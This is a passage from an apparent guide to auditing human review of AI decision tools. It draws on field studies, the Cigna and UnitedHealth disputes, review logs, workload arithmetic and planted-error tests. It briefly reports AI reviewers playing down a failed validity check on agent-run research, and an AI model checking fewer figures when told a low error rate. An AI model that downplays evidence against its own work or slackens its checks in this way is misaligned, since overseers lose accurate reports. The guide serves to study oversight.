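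The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have done. Their assumptions favoured the algorithm, and the teams still compared well with it on harm to children, though Grimon and Mills call the estimates imprecise. It is reasonable to conclude that the teams did better with the algorithm than without it, and that they may also have done better than the algorithm alone. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker, and only that conclusion would earn credit for human review.

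Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, evaluated a similar arrangement in Northampton County with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a risk score alongside the usual case records directed more services and foster-care placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. This reflects well on the tool and on how supervisors used it. But the study again compared them with supervisors who had no score, so it doesn't show how often they would have noticed a wrong score.

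### People checking research by language models

Language models pose a different problem for reviewers, because a wrong answer can be long, fluent and detailed. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out social-science research, from choosing a question to drafting the paper. In 100 runs, the agents worked without human approval and wrote their own code for the data and statistics. In another 100, a person had to approve the research question, the method and the decision to publish, and fixed code handled the data and statistics. Three experts who didn't know which set-up had produced each paper found critical failures in 72% of the runs without these safeguards and 16% of the runs with them.

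The headline comparison combines the effects of human approval and fixed code. Zhu and colleagues separated them in a smaller experiment with 20 runs for each combination:

| | Without human approval | With human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes its own code | 14 of 20 runs failed | 9 of 20 runs failed |
| Fixed code | 7 of 20 runs failed | 4 of 20 runs failed |

Runs with human approval had fewer failures in both rows, but differences of five runs and three runs could easily be due to chance. Even with the rows combined, the difference between 13 failures in 40 runs and 21 in 40 is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

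The scoring also favours the reviewers. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the reviewer refused to publish a flawed study. This fits the purpose of the approval step, which is to stop bad work, but a reviewer who refused to publish anything would have had a perfect record. To judge reviewers, an assessor also needs to know how much good work they rejected.

One of the runs gives an example of a useful approval step. The agents proposed to estimate the effect of a Chinese health insurance scheme by comparing rural and urban residents. A standard statistical check, run by the fixed code, showed that the two groups had already been diverging before the scheme began, so the comparison was invalid. The AI reviewers at first played this down and suggested repairs, but the person in charge saw the same check and refused to publish. That person had the expertise to understand the result,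 a check that the language model hadn't written, and the power to stop the study.

### Whether reviewers reduce discrimination

The people who are meant to protect others from discriminatory AI have preferences of their own. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game that involved repaying money. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

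One group decided alone, another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but they were just as likely to follow it as the fair one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians.

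The reviewers often overrode the AI, however. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by following the advice every time. A company with that record could point to hundreds of overrides as proof of strong oversight. Yet the reviewers didn't single out the AI's discriminatory advice, and their choices still moved in the direction of its bias. This is a good reason not to score oversight by the override rate, the share of all reviewed outputs that reviewers change.

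In its summary of the experiment, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results support the first claim well. On the second, Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals' own preferences biased their choices, but no more with an AI than without one. The task was much simpler than real recruitment, with six facts about each applicant and no CV to read. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, some of the causes seemed to lie with employers. Participants said they would put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

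A large field study from Denmark is more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a job portal and recruitment agency whose recruiters search a CV database for people to contact. Since 2023, the recruiters have first seen a list of 100 candidates recommended by an AI, which they can use or skip. The researchers divided the share of available women whom the recruiters contacted by the same share for men, so 1 would mean equal treatment. The ratio would have been 0.699 if recruiters had contacted the AI's top candidates. It was 0.813 when they skipped the list and 0.854 when they looked at it and then also searched the database themselves.

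Most of the benefit seems to have come from the recruiters' own searches. Among the people they picked from the AI's list, the ratio was 0.791, which is better than the list's but slightly worse than recruiters achieved without AI. Among those they found by searching afterwards, it was 0.876. A reviewer who can only accept or reject names on a list can't add the suitable women it left out.

The evidence that the combination beats recruiters working alone is weak. Recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the job's difficulty or industry, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed. The paper also gives the gap between 0.854 and 0.813 as 0.063, but it is 0.041; the gap between 0.876 and 0.813 is 0.063. The first author works for Jobindex. The ratio measures gender balance and does not show whether recruiters found the best candidates. The improvement over the AI's own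 list is larger and easier to believe.

In a follow-up to the hotline study, Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) also found that racial and socioeconomic disparities were substantially smaller when staff made the decisions with the tool than they would have been if the tool had decided alone. But the disparities were no smaller than before the county introduced the tool. Grimon and Mills, however, found that access to their algorithm halved the disparities in harm between groups of children. By contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on bail decisions in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap.

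These findings can be partly reconciled, because reviewers who depart from an AI tend to bring the results closer to their own habits. Their review can therefore reduce or increase discrimination, depending on whether those habits are fairer than the AI. An assessor can't award points for fairness just because a person is involved. The company needs to compare results for different groups before and after the review.

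### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can lead reviewers to miss problems the system didn't flag, or to act on wrong recommendations despite evidence against them. In the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, complex tasks and time pressure seemed to make people rely too much on the system, while having to answer to others for their decisions reduced the bias. Companies can therefore weaken the bias by giving reviewers enough time and holding them responsible for the mistakes they let through.

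The evidence for automation bias is strong, but much of it comes from cockpits, medical diagnosis and industrial control systems, where a person could in principle know the right answer. Hiring is closer to forecasting, where researchers have more often described algorithm aversion, in which people ignore good advice after seeing the system make mistakes. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment fit that description better. Giving people some control over the algorithm can reduce the aversion. An assessor should look for both problems, because reviewers trained only to distrust the AI may miss fewer of its errors but reject more of its good advice.

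A second cause is declining vigilance. Psychologists know from jobs such as radar monitoring that people struggle to stay attentive when they watch for a long time and little happens. A better AI can make this worse because the reviewer has less to do. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters with a better one. This suggests that people put in less effort when they expect the AI to be right, but the experiment doesn't show how attention changes over a working day. Shorter sessions and more varied work should help, though neither the hotline study nor the Jobindex study tested them.

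People are also more likely to miss errors that are rare. If a tool is wrong once in every 100 outputs, the reviewer is right to agree with it the other 99 times. The reviewer's detection rate, the share of wrong outputs they flag, may therefore fall as the tool improves. This effect is known from visual searches such as baggage screening, but none of the field studies above varied how often the AI was wrong, so its size in reviews of job applications or case files is uncertain. To make errors less rare in what reviewers see, a company could send them the cases where the tool is most likely to be wrong, or mix known errors into their work. Assessors also mix in known errors to measure detection, but reviewers may catch a larger share in a test full of errors than in their ordinary work.

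Lack of independent information is the simplest cause of missed errors, and the field evidence for it is the most consistent. The hotline workers could look up the records that the tool had misread. The social workers in the trial by Grimon and Mills used details from the latest call, the Jobindex recruiters ran their own searches, and the person who rejected the insurance study had a statistical check that the language model hadn't produced. None of these studies randomly gave some reviewers more information than others, so the evidence for a causal effect is indirect. Still, the logic is hard to dispute, because even very careful reviewers have nothing to compare the AI's conclusion with if that is all they see.

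The final cause is loss of skill. Reviewers who always start from the AI's answer may gradually lose the ability to reach their own, and new staff may never acquire it. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise this possibility because the hotline workers they studied had made the same decisions without a score before 2016, and later recruits wouldn't have had that experience. Short experiments can't settle this, and Vaccaro and colleagues say that their 2026 estimates don't establish what happens to skills over time. Having reviewers handle some cases without the AI should help preserve their judgement, but no measured effect yet supports this precaution. An assessor can at least ask how many of a company's reviewers have ever done the work without AI.

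### Whether explanations help

It is unclear whether reviewers catch more errors when the AI explains its output, for instance by listing the factors that raised or lowered a score. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people working with AI performed compared with people alone, or with whichever of people or AI did better alone. Displaying the AI's confidence in its answer made no significant difference either. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but they didn't report the same association for gains over the better of the two.

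The newer result doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors. If an AI is usually right, explanations that make people more willing to follow it will raise their average performance, even if they never notice another mistake. If the explanations are just as persuasive when the AI is wrong, people will catch fewer of its errors. To find out whether an explanation improves review, a researcher has to look separately at the AI's wrong outputs.

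De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped users to understand how the algorithm worked but not to judge whether its output was correct. The hotline staff saw only a score, with no explanation, and still corrected some of the wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation that listed the inputs might have revealed the zeros, or might have persuaded the staff that they didn't need to open the original records.

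In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the screen showed how much each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade. Participants with the generic AI could see that it marked men higher than women for their gender, yet they followed its advice as often as others followed the fair AI's. Showing professionals evidence of discrimination was therefore not enough to make them act on it. The experiment had no group that saw the advice without the explanation, so it is unclear whether the explanation made things better or worse.

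An assessor shouldn't give a company points simply for having an explanation feature. An explanation is most likely to be useful if it points the reviewer to something they can check, such as the passage in a CV that a low score depends on. The company should be able to show that, with the feature, reviewers flag more of the wrong outputs and don't change more of the correct ones.

### What this means for the invented employer

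None of these studies provides a detection rate that would apply to the invented employer's two reviewers. The hotline workers were experienced and could consult extensive records, and the Jobindex recruiters could search for candidates the AI had missed. The employer hasn't yet shown that its reviewers have similar advantages. If the employer cites this research as proof that human review works, the auditor should ask which of the studies' conditions also hold for the employer's reviewers.

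The auditor should also ask how well the tool and the reviewers each do alone. The employer could have the reviewers assess a sample of applications without seeing the tool's results, then compare both sets of answers with an agreed standard. If the reviewers do better than the tool, they have a reasonable chance of improving its decisions. If the tool does better, the employer needs to show what the reviewers add, such as knowledge of the job or information in the application that the tool can't use. If the reviewers see only a score, they can't tell a wrong rejection from a right one, so the auditor can withhold credit for catching errors without running a test.

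## Reading the workflow, the logs and the workload

A company that has used an AI system for a while already holds much of the evidence an auditor needs, and the auditor can use it before running any tests. The company's software has recorded when reviewers opened cases and what they changed, and the reviewers know how they really work. The auditor first traces one decision from the input to its effect, because a time stamp is easy to misread without knowing what event produced it. The auditor then draws a sample of cases, extracts their logs, and interviews and observes the reviewers.

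### Tracing one decision

The auditor should start by tracing a rejected case, since reviewers may look least closely at rejections. At each step, the auditor notes who or what acts on the case, what they can see, and whether a person could change the result there. At the invented employer, whose AI tool scores 10,000 job applications a year, the path might run from the web form to the score, then to the cut-off that turns the score into a proposal, then to the reviewer's screen, and finally to the applicant's letter. Whoever chose the cut-off also affects the result, and moving it slightly could change more results than the two reviewers do in a year.

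ProPublica described a choice of this kind in March 2023, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna, a large American health insurer, has a review system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) that flags a claim if the patient's diagnosis isn't on the company's list for that test or treatment. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test that it had been paying for without review. Officials estimated that this would add more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added the test. An auditor who started at the doctors' screens would have missed this decision, which affected these patients most.

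Some applications never get a human review. A web form might reject an applicant over a screening question, the software might fail to read a file, or the system might confirm a result automatically when a reviewer misses a deadline. To find such cases, the auditor compares the number of applications that arrived with the number that reached a reviewer, and asks the employer to explain any difference. The invented employer's log has one confirmation for each of the 10,000 scored applications, but that count leaves out any applications that never received a score.

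### Drawing the sample

The auditor, not the company, should choose the cases. They should come from the system that receives the applications, because a review log leaves out cases nobody reviewed. The period sampled should begin before staff knew about the audit. The sample should cover every reviewer and include both busy and quiet weeks.

A random sample lets the auditor put an upper limit on how common a fault is. If 1% of rejections went out before anyone had reviewed them, a random sample of 300 rejections would have only about a 5% chance of missing them all. An auditor who finds none in 300 can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below 1%. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to work out how many AI drafts a person should check, without finding a mistake, before trusting the rest. The number is roughly three divided by the error rate the person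 will accept.

The auditor also needs a sample of cases more likely to reveal problems, such as the fastest reviews, overrides, appeals and results close to the cut-off. These cases can show how oversight fails, but the auditor can't use them to estimate how often it fails.

### What the logs can show

For each sampled case, the auditor extracts the review time, any override, the reviewer's reasons, any escalation to a more senior person and the outcome of any appeal. Each indicator is useful, but a company can score well on any of them without good oversight.

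| Indicator | What it can show | What it cannot show | How a company could get a good figure without good oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | Whether the reviewer had time to read the case | Whether the reviewer read it | The timer runs while the case is open but unattended, or the "confirm" button stays inactive for a minute |
| Override rate | Whether reviewers can change results and sometimes do | Whether the changes were right, or how many errors remain | Managers set a quota for overrides, or reviewers make changes that don't matter |
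| Recorded reasons | Which facts the reviewer says they considered | Whether those facts led to the decision | Reviewers paste standard text or have a language model write the reasons |
| Escalations | Whether difficult cases reach someone more senior | Whether reviewers recognised all the difficult cases | The software escalates a fixed share of cases, and the senior person confirms them all |
| Appeal outcomes | Some of the wrong decisions that review let through | Errors that affected people who didn't appeal | The company makes appeals hard to find, or lets close colleagues decide them |

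The reasons given for decisions are worth reading one by one. "Insufficient experience" could apply to almost any rejected applicant. "No experience with night shifts, which the advert requires" is better because the auditor can check it against the application. If the application mentions night shift work, whoever wrote the reason either reviewed the file carelessly or didn't read it.

People often misread appeal outcomes as error rates. A lawsuit against another American insurer, UnitedHealth, concerns a tool that predicts how many days of care a patient needs. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, traces the tool's widely quoted "90% error rate" to the complaint. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appeals against denials linked to the tool succeeded, but that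 only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Even if both figures are right, we can't tell from them how many of the other denials were wrong, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

Even when few people appeal, a high success rate suggests that the first review missed errors a second look could find, and the auditor should ask what the second reviewer saw that the first didn't. A low number of appeals is much weaker evidence in the company's favour. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, and former employees said the company knew that many patients would pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble. Rejected job applicants have even less reason to appeal if nobody has told them that a tool scored their application.

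A failed appeal doesn't always mean the first decision was right. ProPublica reported on a patient whom Cigna refused to reimburse for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency, although the test was how his doctor had found it. An outside reviewer then judged the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The first appeal would have looked like confirmation of a sound decision in Cigna's log.

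### The workload check

An auditor can calculate whether reviewers had enough time to do what the company claims. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition for a real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs in a period, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the reviewers' available time. If V × L exceeds C, reviewers must skip some cases or check them less thoroughly. Naito presents the formula as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, but an auditor can use it as plain arithmetic for one company.

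The invented employer's two reviewers logged 100 hours for the 10,000 applications. Suppose that a careful review takes four minutes:

- Time spent on each application: 100 hours ÷ 10,000 = 36 seconds
- Time needed for careful reviews: 10,000 × 4 minutes = about 667 hours
- Share of the needed time that the reviewers had: 100 ÷ 667 = about 15%

In 100 hours, the reviewers could have reviewed 1,500 applications carefully, but only by ignoring the other 8,500.

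The result depends on the figure of four minutes per application, so the auditor has to justify it. The auditor could time experienced recruiters as they assess a few dozen applications without time pressure, and use their typical time. In this case, the exact figure hardly matters, because even at one minute per application the reviewers would have needed about 167 hours.

An average can also hide large differences between cases, because the reviewers may have spent much longer on the applications that worried them. If they spent four minutes on each of the 450 results they changed, or 30 hours in total, that left about 26 seconds for each of the 9,550 they confirmed. The auditor should therefore ask for the time spent per case and look at the confirmed rejections separately.

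The employer might have a good explanation for the short review times in the log. Reviewers may have read applications on paper before opening them in the system, in which case the log understates their time. Some rejections also take only seconds to check, for instance if an applicant for a driving job has no driving licence. The auditor can test the first explanation against rotas and the second by counting such cases in the sample. If neither explains the short times, the auditor should mark the checklist item about review time as "not met".

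Short reviews can be reasonable. In Lijo's model of checking, it makes sense to spend less time as the AI's error rate falls, and to stop once errors are so rare that looking for them takes more time than it saves, even if a single missed error would do serious damage. But Lijo counts the harm an error does to anyone, and a wrong rejection harms the applicant far more than the employer. Lijo also compares two imaginary analysts who receive the same AI draft with two wrong figures. One corrects them in 34 minutes, while the other approves the draft in six. The second analyst looks more efficient until someone finds the errors, so an auditor should never read review times without checking which errors the reviewers missed.

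Research on patent examiners, which Naito cites, provides some evidence from real work that less time leads to weaker review. Promotion reduces the hours examiners get for each application. After promotion, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. A patent examiner's work differs from a recruiter's, so the auditor can't use this research to estimate how many errors the invented employer's reviewers miss at 36 seconds.

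### Seconds per claim at Cigna

In the best-known dispute about review times, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had signed off over 300,000 PxDx denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor denied about 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Former employees said that doctors signed denials in batches without opening patient files, and one recalled that 50 took about 10 seconds. That would be 0.2 seconds each, so the 1.2 seconds is better treated as an average over a batch process than as the time a doctor spent looking at a particular claim.

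Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients say that Cigna's doctors rubber-stamped the denials. Cigna replies that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and wouldn't support the patients' claims anyway. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary but denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

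An assessor doesn't have to settle that last point. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) covers both systems that follow fixed rules and those that use AI, since a person can rubber-stamp the decisions of either. The more important disagreement is about what the doctors needed to see. A few seconds might be enough to compare two codes, though 1.2 seconds would be very little even for that, but a few seconds wouldn't be enough to judge whether a particular patient needed the test.

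No court has yet decided how long the doctors spent or whether their review was adequate. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, rejected the patients' main claim for benefits but let some of them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and California's unfair competition law. As Courthouse News explained, a judge at that stage decides only whether a claim is plausible. The judge also dismissed three patients because, according to Cigna, PxDx had never evaluated their claims. An auditor should likewise confirm that the system under review handled every case in a sample.

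The lawsuit is more than three years old but still at an early stage. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reported that patients asked the court on 30 October to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) lists the trial date the court had set as 30 November 2027. Until the court rules, an assessor can cite the 1.2 seconds as a figure that journalists reported from company documents and that Cigna disputes.

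### What an override rate can show

In the invented employer's logs, reviewers overrode the tool on 450 of the 10,000 applications, a rate of 4.5%. This shows that they can change results and sometimes do, but the rate alone doesn't measure how well they review. It would be the same whether they corrected all 450 of the tool's mistakes or changed 450 sound results. Reviewers with a plausible override rate can also miss many errors, which the auditor can discover only by testing them with cases whose right answer is known.

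A very low override rate is a better warning sign, though it isn't proof either. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because its rules on personal data lacked a proper basis in statute, not because it found that clerks had failed to review the profiles. The government ended the scheme in 2019.

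The Polish figure could mean that the profiles were nearly always right or that clerks seldom questioned them. It might also leave out some disagreement, because a clerk who entered a person's answers could have influenced the profile by wording an answer differently, and an override log would not have recorded this. An auditor who finds a rate this low should ask reviewers whether they have ways to get around the system without overriding it.

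Comparing individual reviewers' rates is often more informative than looking at the overall rate. Suppose the invented employer's two reviewers each handled 5,000 applications, and one changed 400 results while the other changed 50. Their rates would be 8% and 1%, but the overall rate would still be 4.5%. If the software assigned applications at random, the difference would be far too large to be chance, and an applicant's prospects would depend partly on which reviewer they got. The logs wouldn't show which reviewer was right. To find out, the auditor could give both reviewers the same applications and compare their reasons. But if one reviewer handles engineers and the other handles sales staff, their rates may differ because the tool works better for one group.

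Overrides may decline over time because the tool has improved or because reviewers have stopped checking its outputs. Naito's formulas show why these causes are hard to tell apart. If a tool produces V outputs, each with a probability p of being wrong, and reviewers detect a share d of the errors, the company records V × p × d errors and misses V × p × (1 − d). A fall in either p or d reduces the recorded number, but a fall in d means more errors reach the people affected.

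The auditor should therefore look at when the change happened. An abrupt drop after a software update may reflect a better tool, while one after a new speed target or a colleague's departure suggests less careful review. News of a better tool can itself reduce checking. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI model reviewing draft briefs checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each when it worked from an error rate one-tenth of the true one. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it worked from the true rate. Because the reviewer was an AI model, the result is only a reason to look for the same pattern in people.

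A company can also pass the workload check one year and fail it the next. Naito writes about fields such as patents and court filings, where anyone can submit and generative AI makes submissions easier to produce. Job applications seem to fit that description too. In Naito's model, if the review workload grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Nobody has measured the growth rate for job applications here, but the auditor can calculate the employer's own rate from several years of logs.

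### Interviewing and observing reviewers

Logs don't show why reviewers agree with a system. The auditor should interview reviewers individually, without a manager present, and ask about particular events. "When did you last disagree with the tool, and what happened?" is more useful than "Are you free to disagree?", because the answer to the second question is already in the policy. The auditor should also ask how many cases managers expect them to review in a day, whether overrides take extra work, and who took the blame for the last mistake. The European Union's TechDispatch cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little real control over.

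Targets can discourage disagreement without forbidding it. At the invented employer, an average of 36 seconds per application means 100 applications an hour. Loring and Baptista point out that a reviewer who may reject an output but must clear several hundred items by the end of the day is in a different position from one with the time and support to disagree. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes a more direct target in internal documents from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the tool in that lawsuit. Staff were supposed to keep patients' stays within 1% of the number of days the tool had predicted, and risked discipline if they didn't. If the account is accurate, an auditor could learn very little about the tool from a high rate of agreement there, because the target would explain most of it.

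A former Cigna doctor's account shows what an interview can add to a log. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Debby Day found mistakes in files that nurses had prepared, such as the wrong patient or the wrong body part. She said that her managers put her on a performance improvement plan and told her to work faster. A doctor who stops to correct files could look like a poor performer in a log that records only review times. Day reviewed requests for approval before treatment, not PxDx claims, and her account is one side of a dispute with her employer.

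The auditor should check such accounts against appraisals, bonus rules and the reports that managers receive. ProPublica found that Cigna's medical directors got a monthly scorecard with the number of PxDx cases they had handled. The scorecard shows what the company chose to measure, though it doesn't prove that anyone was penalized for being slow. If the invented employer's managers receive weekly figures on speed and none on errors, the auditor should say so in the audit report.

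Watching reviewers work helps the auditor interpret the times in the log. The auditor sits beside a reviewer for an hour or two and notes which documents the reviewer opens and what they compare. People tend to work more carefully when someone is watching, so the auditor should treat the session as the reviewer's best work. If a reviewer takes three minutes per application during the visit and the log shows 36 seconds for the rest of the year, the reviewer knows how to do the job but probably doesn't usually have time for it.

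A company that relies on its reviewers should be able to produce this kind of evidence when someone challenges a decision. Drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud argued that the decisions were automated, and Uber replied that its staff had reviewed them. A lower court accepted Uber's explanation in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was not much more than a symbolic act. This is a court finding, unlike the claims against Cigna, but it covers only the drivers in that case. Uber is appealing a 2026 fine in the wider dispute over how it deactivates drivers.

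## Testing reviewers with planted errors

Logs and interviews show an auditor how reviewers work, but not how many wrong results they let through. In a planted-error test, the auditor mixes known errors into the reviewers' work and counts how many they catch.

People can be very confident about work that contains errors they have missed, so asking reviewers how well they do, though cheaper than testing them, can mislead. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed tasks with an AI coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The programmers left 43 of these defects unresolved, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

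Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, warn that checklists are efficient but can also lead an assessor to approve oversight that doesn't work. Tests of whether people detect and override wrong outputs give better evidence, but they take time and expertise. One solution they suggest is to add a test when the checklist doesn't show whether oversight works. This applies to the invented employer, where the checklist hasn't established whether the two reviewers catch errors.

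### Tests in airports and laboratories

Other high-risk sectors already test people this way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives two American examples. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the live X-ray images that airport screeners watch, and measures how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions.

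Airports also use covert tests, in which an inspector tries to carry a prohibited item through the checkpoint. A projected image tests only the person at the screen, while a covert test also covers the scanner and the bag search. Similarly, an auditor of a hiring tool can show reviewers a wrong proposal for a test application, which measures whether they notice it, or send a fictitious application through the employer's web form, which tests the whole process. With the second method, the auditor can't be sure that the tool will make a mistake.

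### Choosing realistic errors

The planted errors should resemble the mistakes the tool makes. The auditor can find examples in past appeals and overrides, and in a sample of applications that experienced recruiters have assessed without seeing the tool's results. A hiring tool might fail to recognise a foreign qualification, misread employment dates, or give a high score to a CV that copies the wording of the job advert. The test should include both wrong rejections and wrong interview proposals, since reviewers may check one more carefully than the other.

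The severity of an error also affects how often reviewers catch it. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, changed some of the scores an AI system had given teaching videos on a scale of 1 to 5, and tested whether 12 experts caught the errors. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. In the programming study, the share of silent defects that people resolved ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another.

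A company could raise its detection rate considerably by planting easier errors. To prevent this, the auditor should choose the errors and report the detection rate for each type and severity as well as overall.

Reviewers can't detect some errors from what is on their screen. If a transcript is garbled and the reviewer can't play the recording, they can't tell what the applicant really said. Dong and colleagues left out errors that experts couldn't verify from the video, which makes sense for a study of the experts' judgement. But a wrong rejection harms an applicant whether or not the reviewer could have caught it. If the tool makes undetectable errors, an auditor should include some in the test and report them separately as a fault in the design of the review.

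### Fixing the true answers

Before the test, the auditor needs the right answer for every test case, including those in which the tool's proposal is correct. For job applications, two experienced recruiters could independently assess each application against the job's written requirements, without seeing the tool's proposal. The auditor then keeps the cases on which the recruiters agree and can point to the facts that decided their assessment.

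The auditor should prepare more cases than the test requires. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of the AI's scores but had to discard 8 as invalid planted errors.

Experts can agree and still be wrong. One of the videos placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. If a question requires technical knowledge, such as whether a foreign nursing licence is valid, the auditor should ask a specialist.

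Keeping only the clear cases makes the answers more reliable, but the auditor then learns little about how reviewers handle borderline applications. Reviewers will probably do worse on those, so the auditor should say that the results apply only to clear errors.

### Running the test without harming applicants

Reviewers should know that the company runs planted-error tests, but not when they happen or which cases are tests. The test cases need the same layout as real ones, plausible dates and no repeated names. Managers who could warn the reviewers shouldn't know the details either.

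The auditor at the invented employer uses 1,000 test cases, and the tool's proposal is wrong in 100 of them. Spread over half a year, the 1,000 cases would add about 40 a week to the reviewers' usual 190 or so. At the reviewers' average of 36 seconds per application, the test would take 10 hours in total. The employer should pay for those hours in addition to the normal review time, or the test will leave the reviewers less time for real applicants.

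The order of the cases can affect the results. In the programming study, some tasks contained an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail. The programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but an obvious failure seems to make people more careful only briefly. The auditor should place the planted errors at random so that they don't cluster after an obvious one.

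No real applicant should receive a deliberately wrong result. The auditor can write fictitious applications or reuse old ones for jobs the employer has already filled. Old applications still contain personal data, so the auditor needs a legal basis for using them and should remove identifying details. A marker hidden from the reviewers should stop the software from sending letters for test cases or giving them interview slots. The auditor should first try this with a single case. If the tool scores applicants relative to each other, the test cases must also stay out of that calculation.

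After the test, the auditor shows each reviewer the errors they missed and the correct results they changed, and asks how they reached each decision. Occasionally a reviewer will have a good argument that the answer key is wrong, and the auditor should then correct it for every reviewer. The employer should use the results to improve the process and avoid disciplining people for individual misses, because reviewers who fear for their jobs may start hunting for test cases instead of reviewing applications normally.

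### Detection, correction and wrongful overrides

The auditor scores the test with three rates:

| Rate | Meaning | Invented employer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of wrong outputs that reviewers flag as wrong | 65 of 100 = 65% | 55% to 74% |
| Correction rate | Share of wrong outputs that reviewers change to the right outcome | 52 of 100 = 52% | 42% to 62% |
| Wrongful override rate | Share of correct outputs that reviewers change to a wrong outcome | 18 of 900 = 2% | 1.3% to 3.1% |

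The intervals show how much chance could have affected each rate. They assume the test cases are a fair sample of the errors the tool makes, and they apply only to these two reviewers.

The detection rate and the correction rate differ because the reviewers flagged 13 wrong results without changing them. The applicants in these cases would have been no better off than if nobody had noticed the errors. In the debrief, the auditor should ask what happened in each case. The reviewer may have been unsure, or may have passed the case to a manager who never replied. If a manager later corrected the result before it took effect, the auditor should count it as a correction by the company's oversight as a whole.

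The wrongful override rate looks small, but it applies to far more cases than the other two rates. If the audit didn't measure it, reviewers could get a perfect correction rate by reversing everything the tool proposed.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Reviewers may correct more errors because they have got better at recognising them or because they overrule the tool more readily. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. Psychologists use it to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint shape is present on a screen. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study how well people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs.

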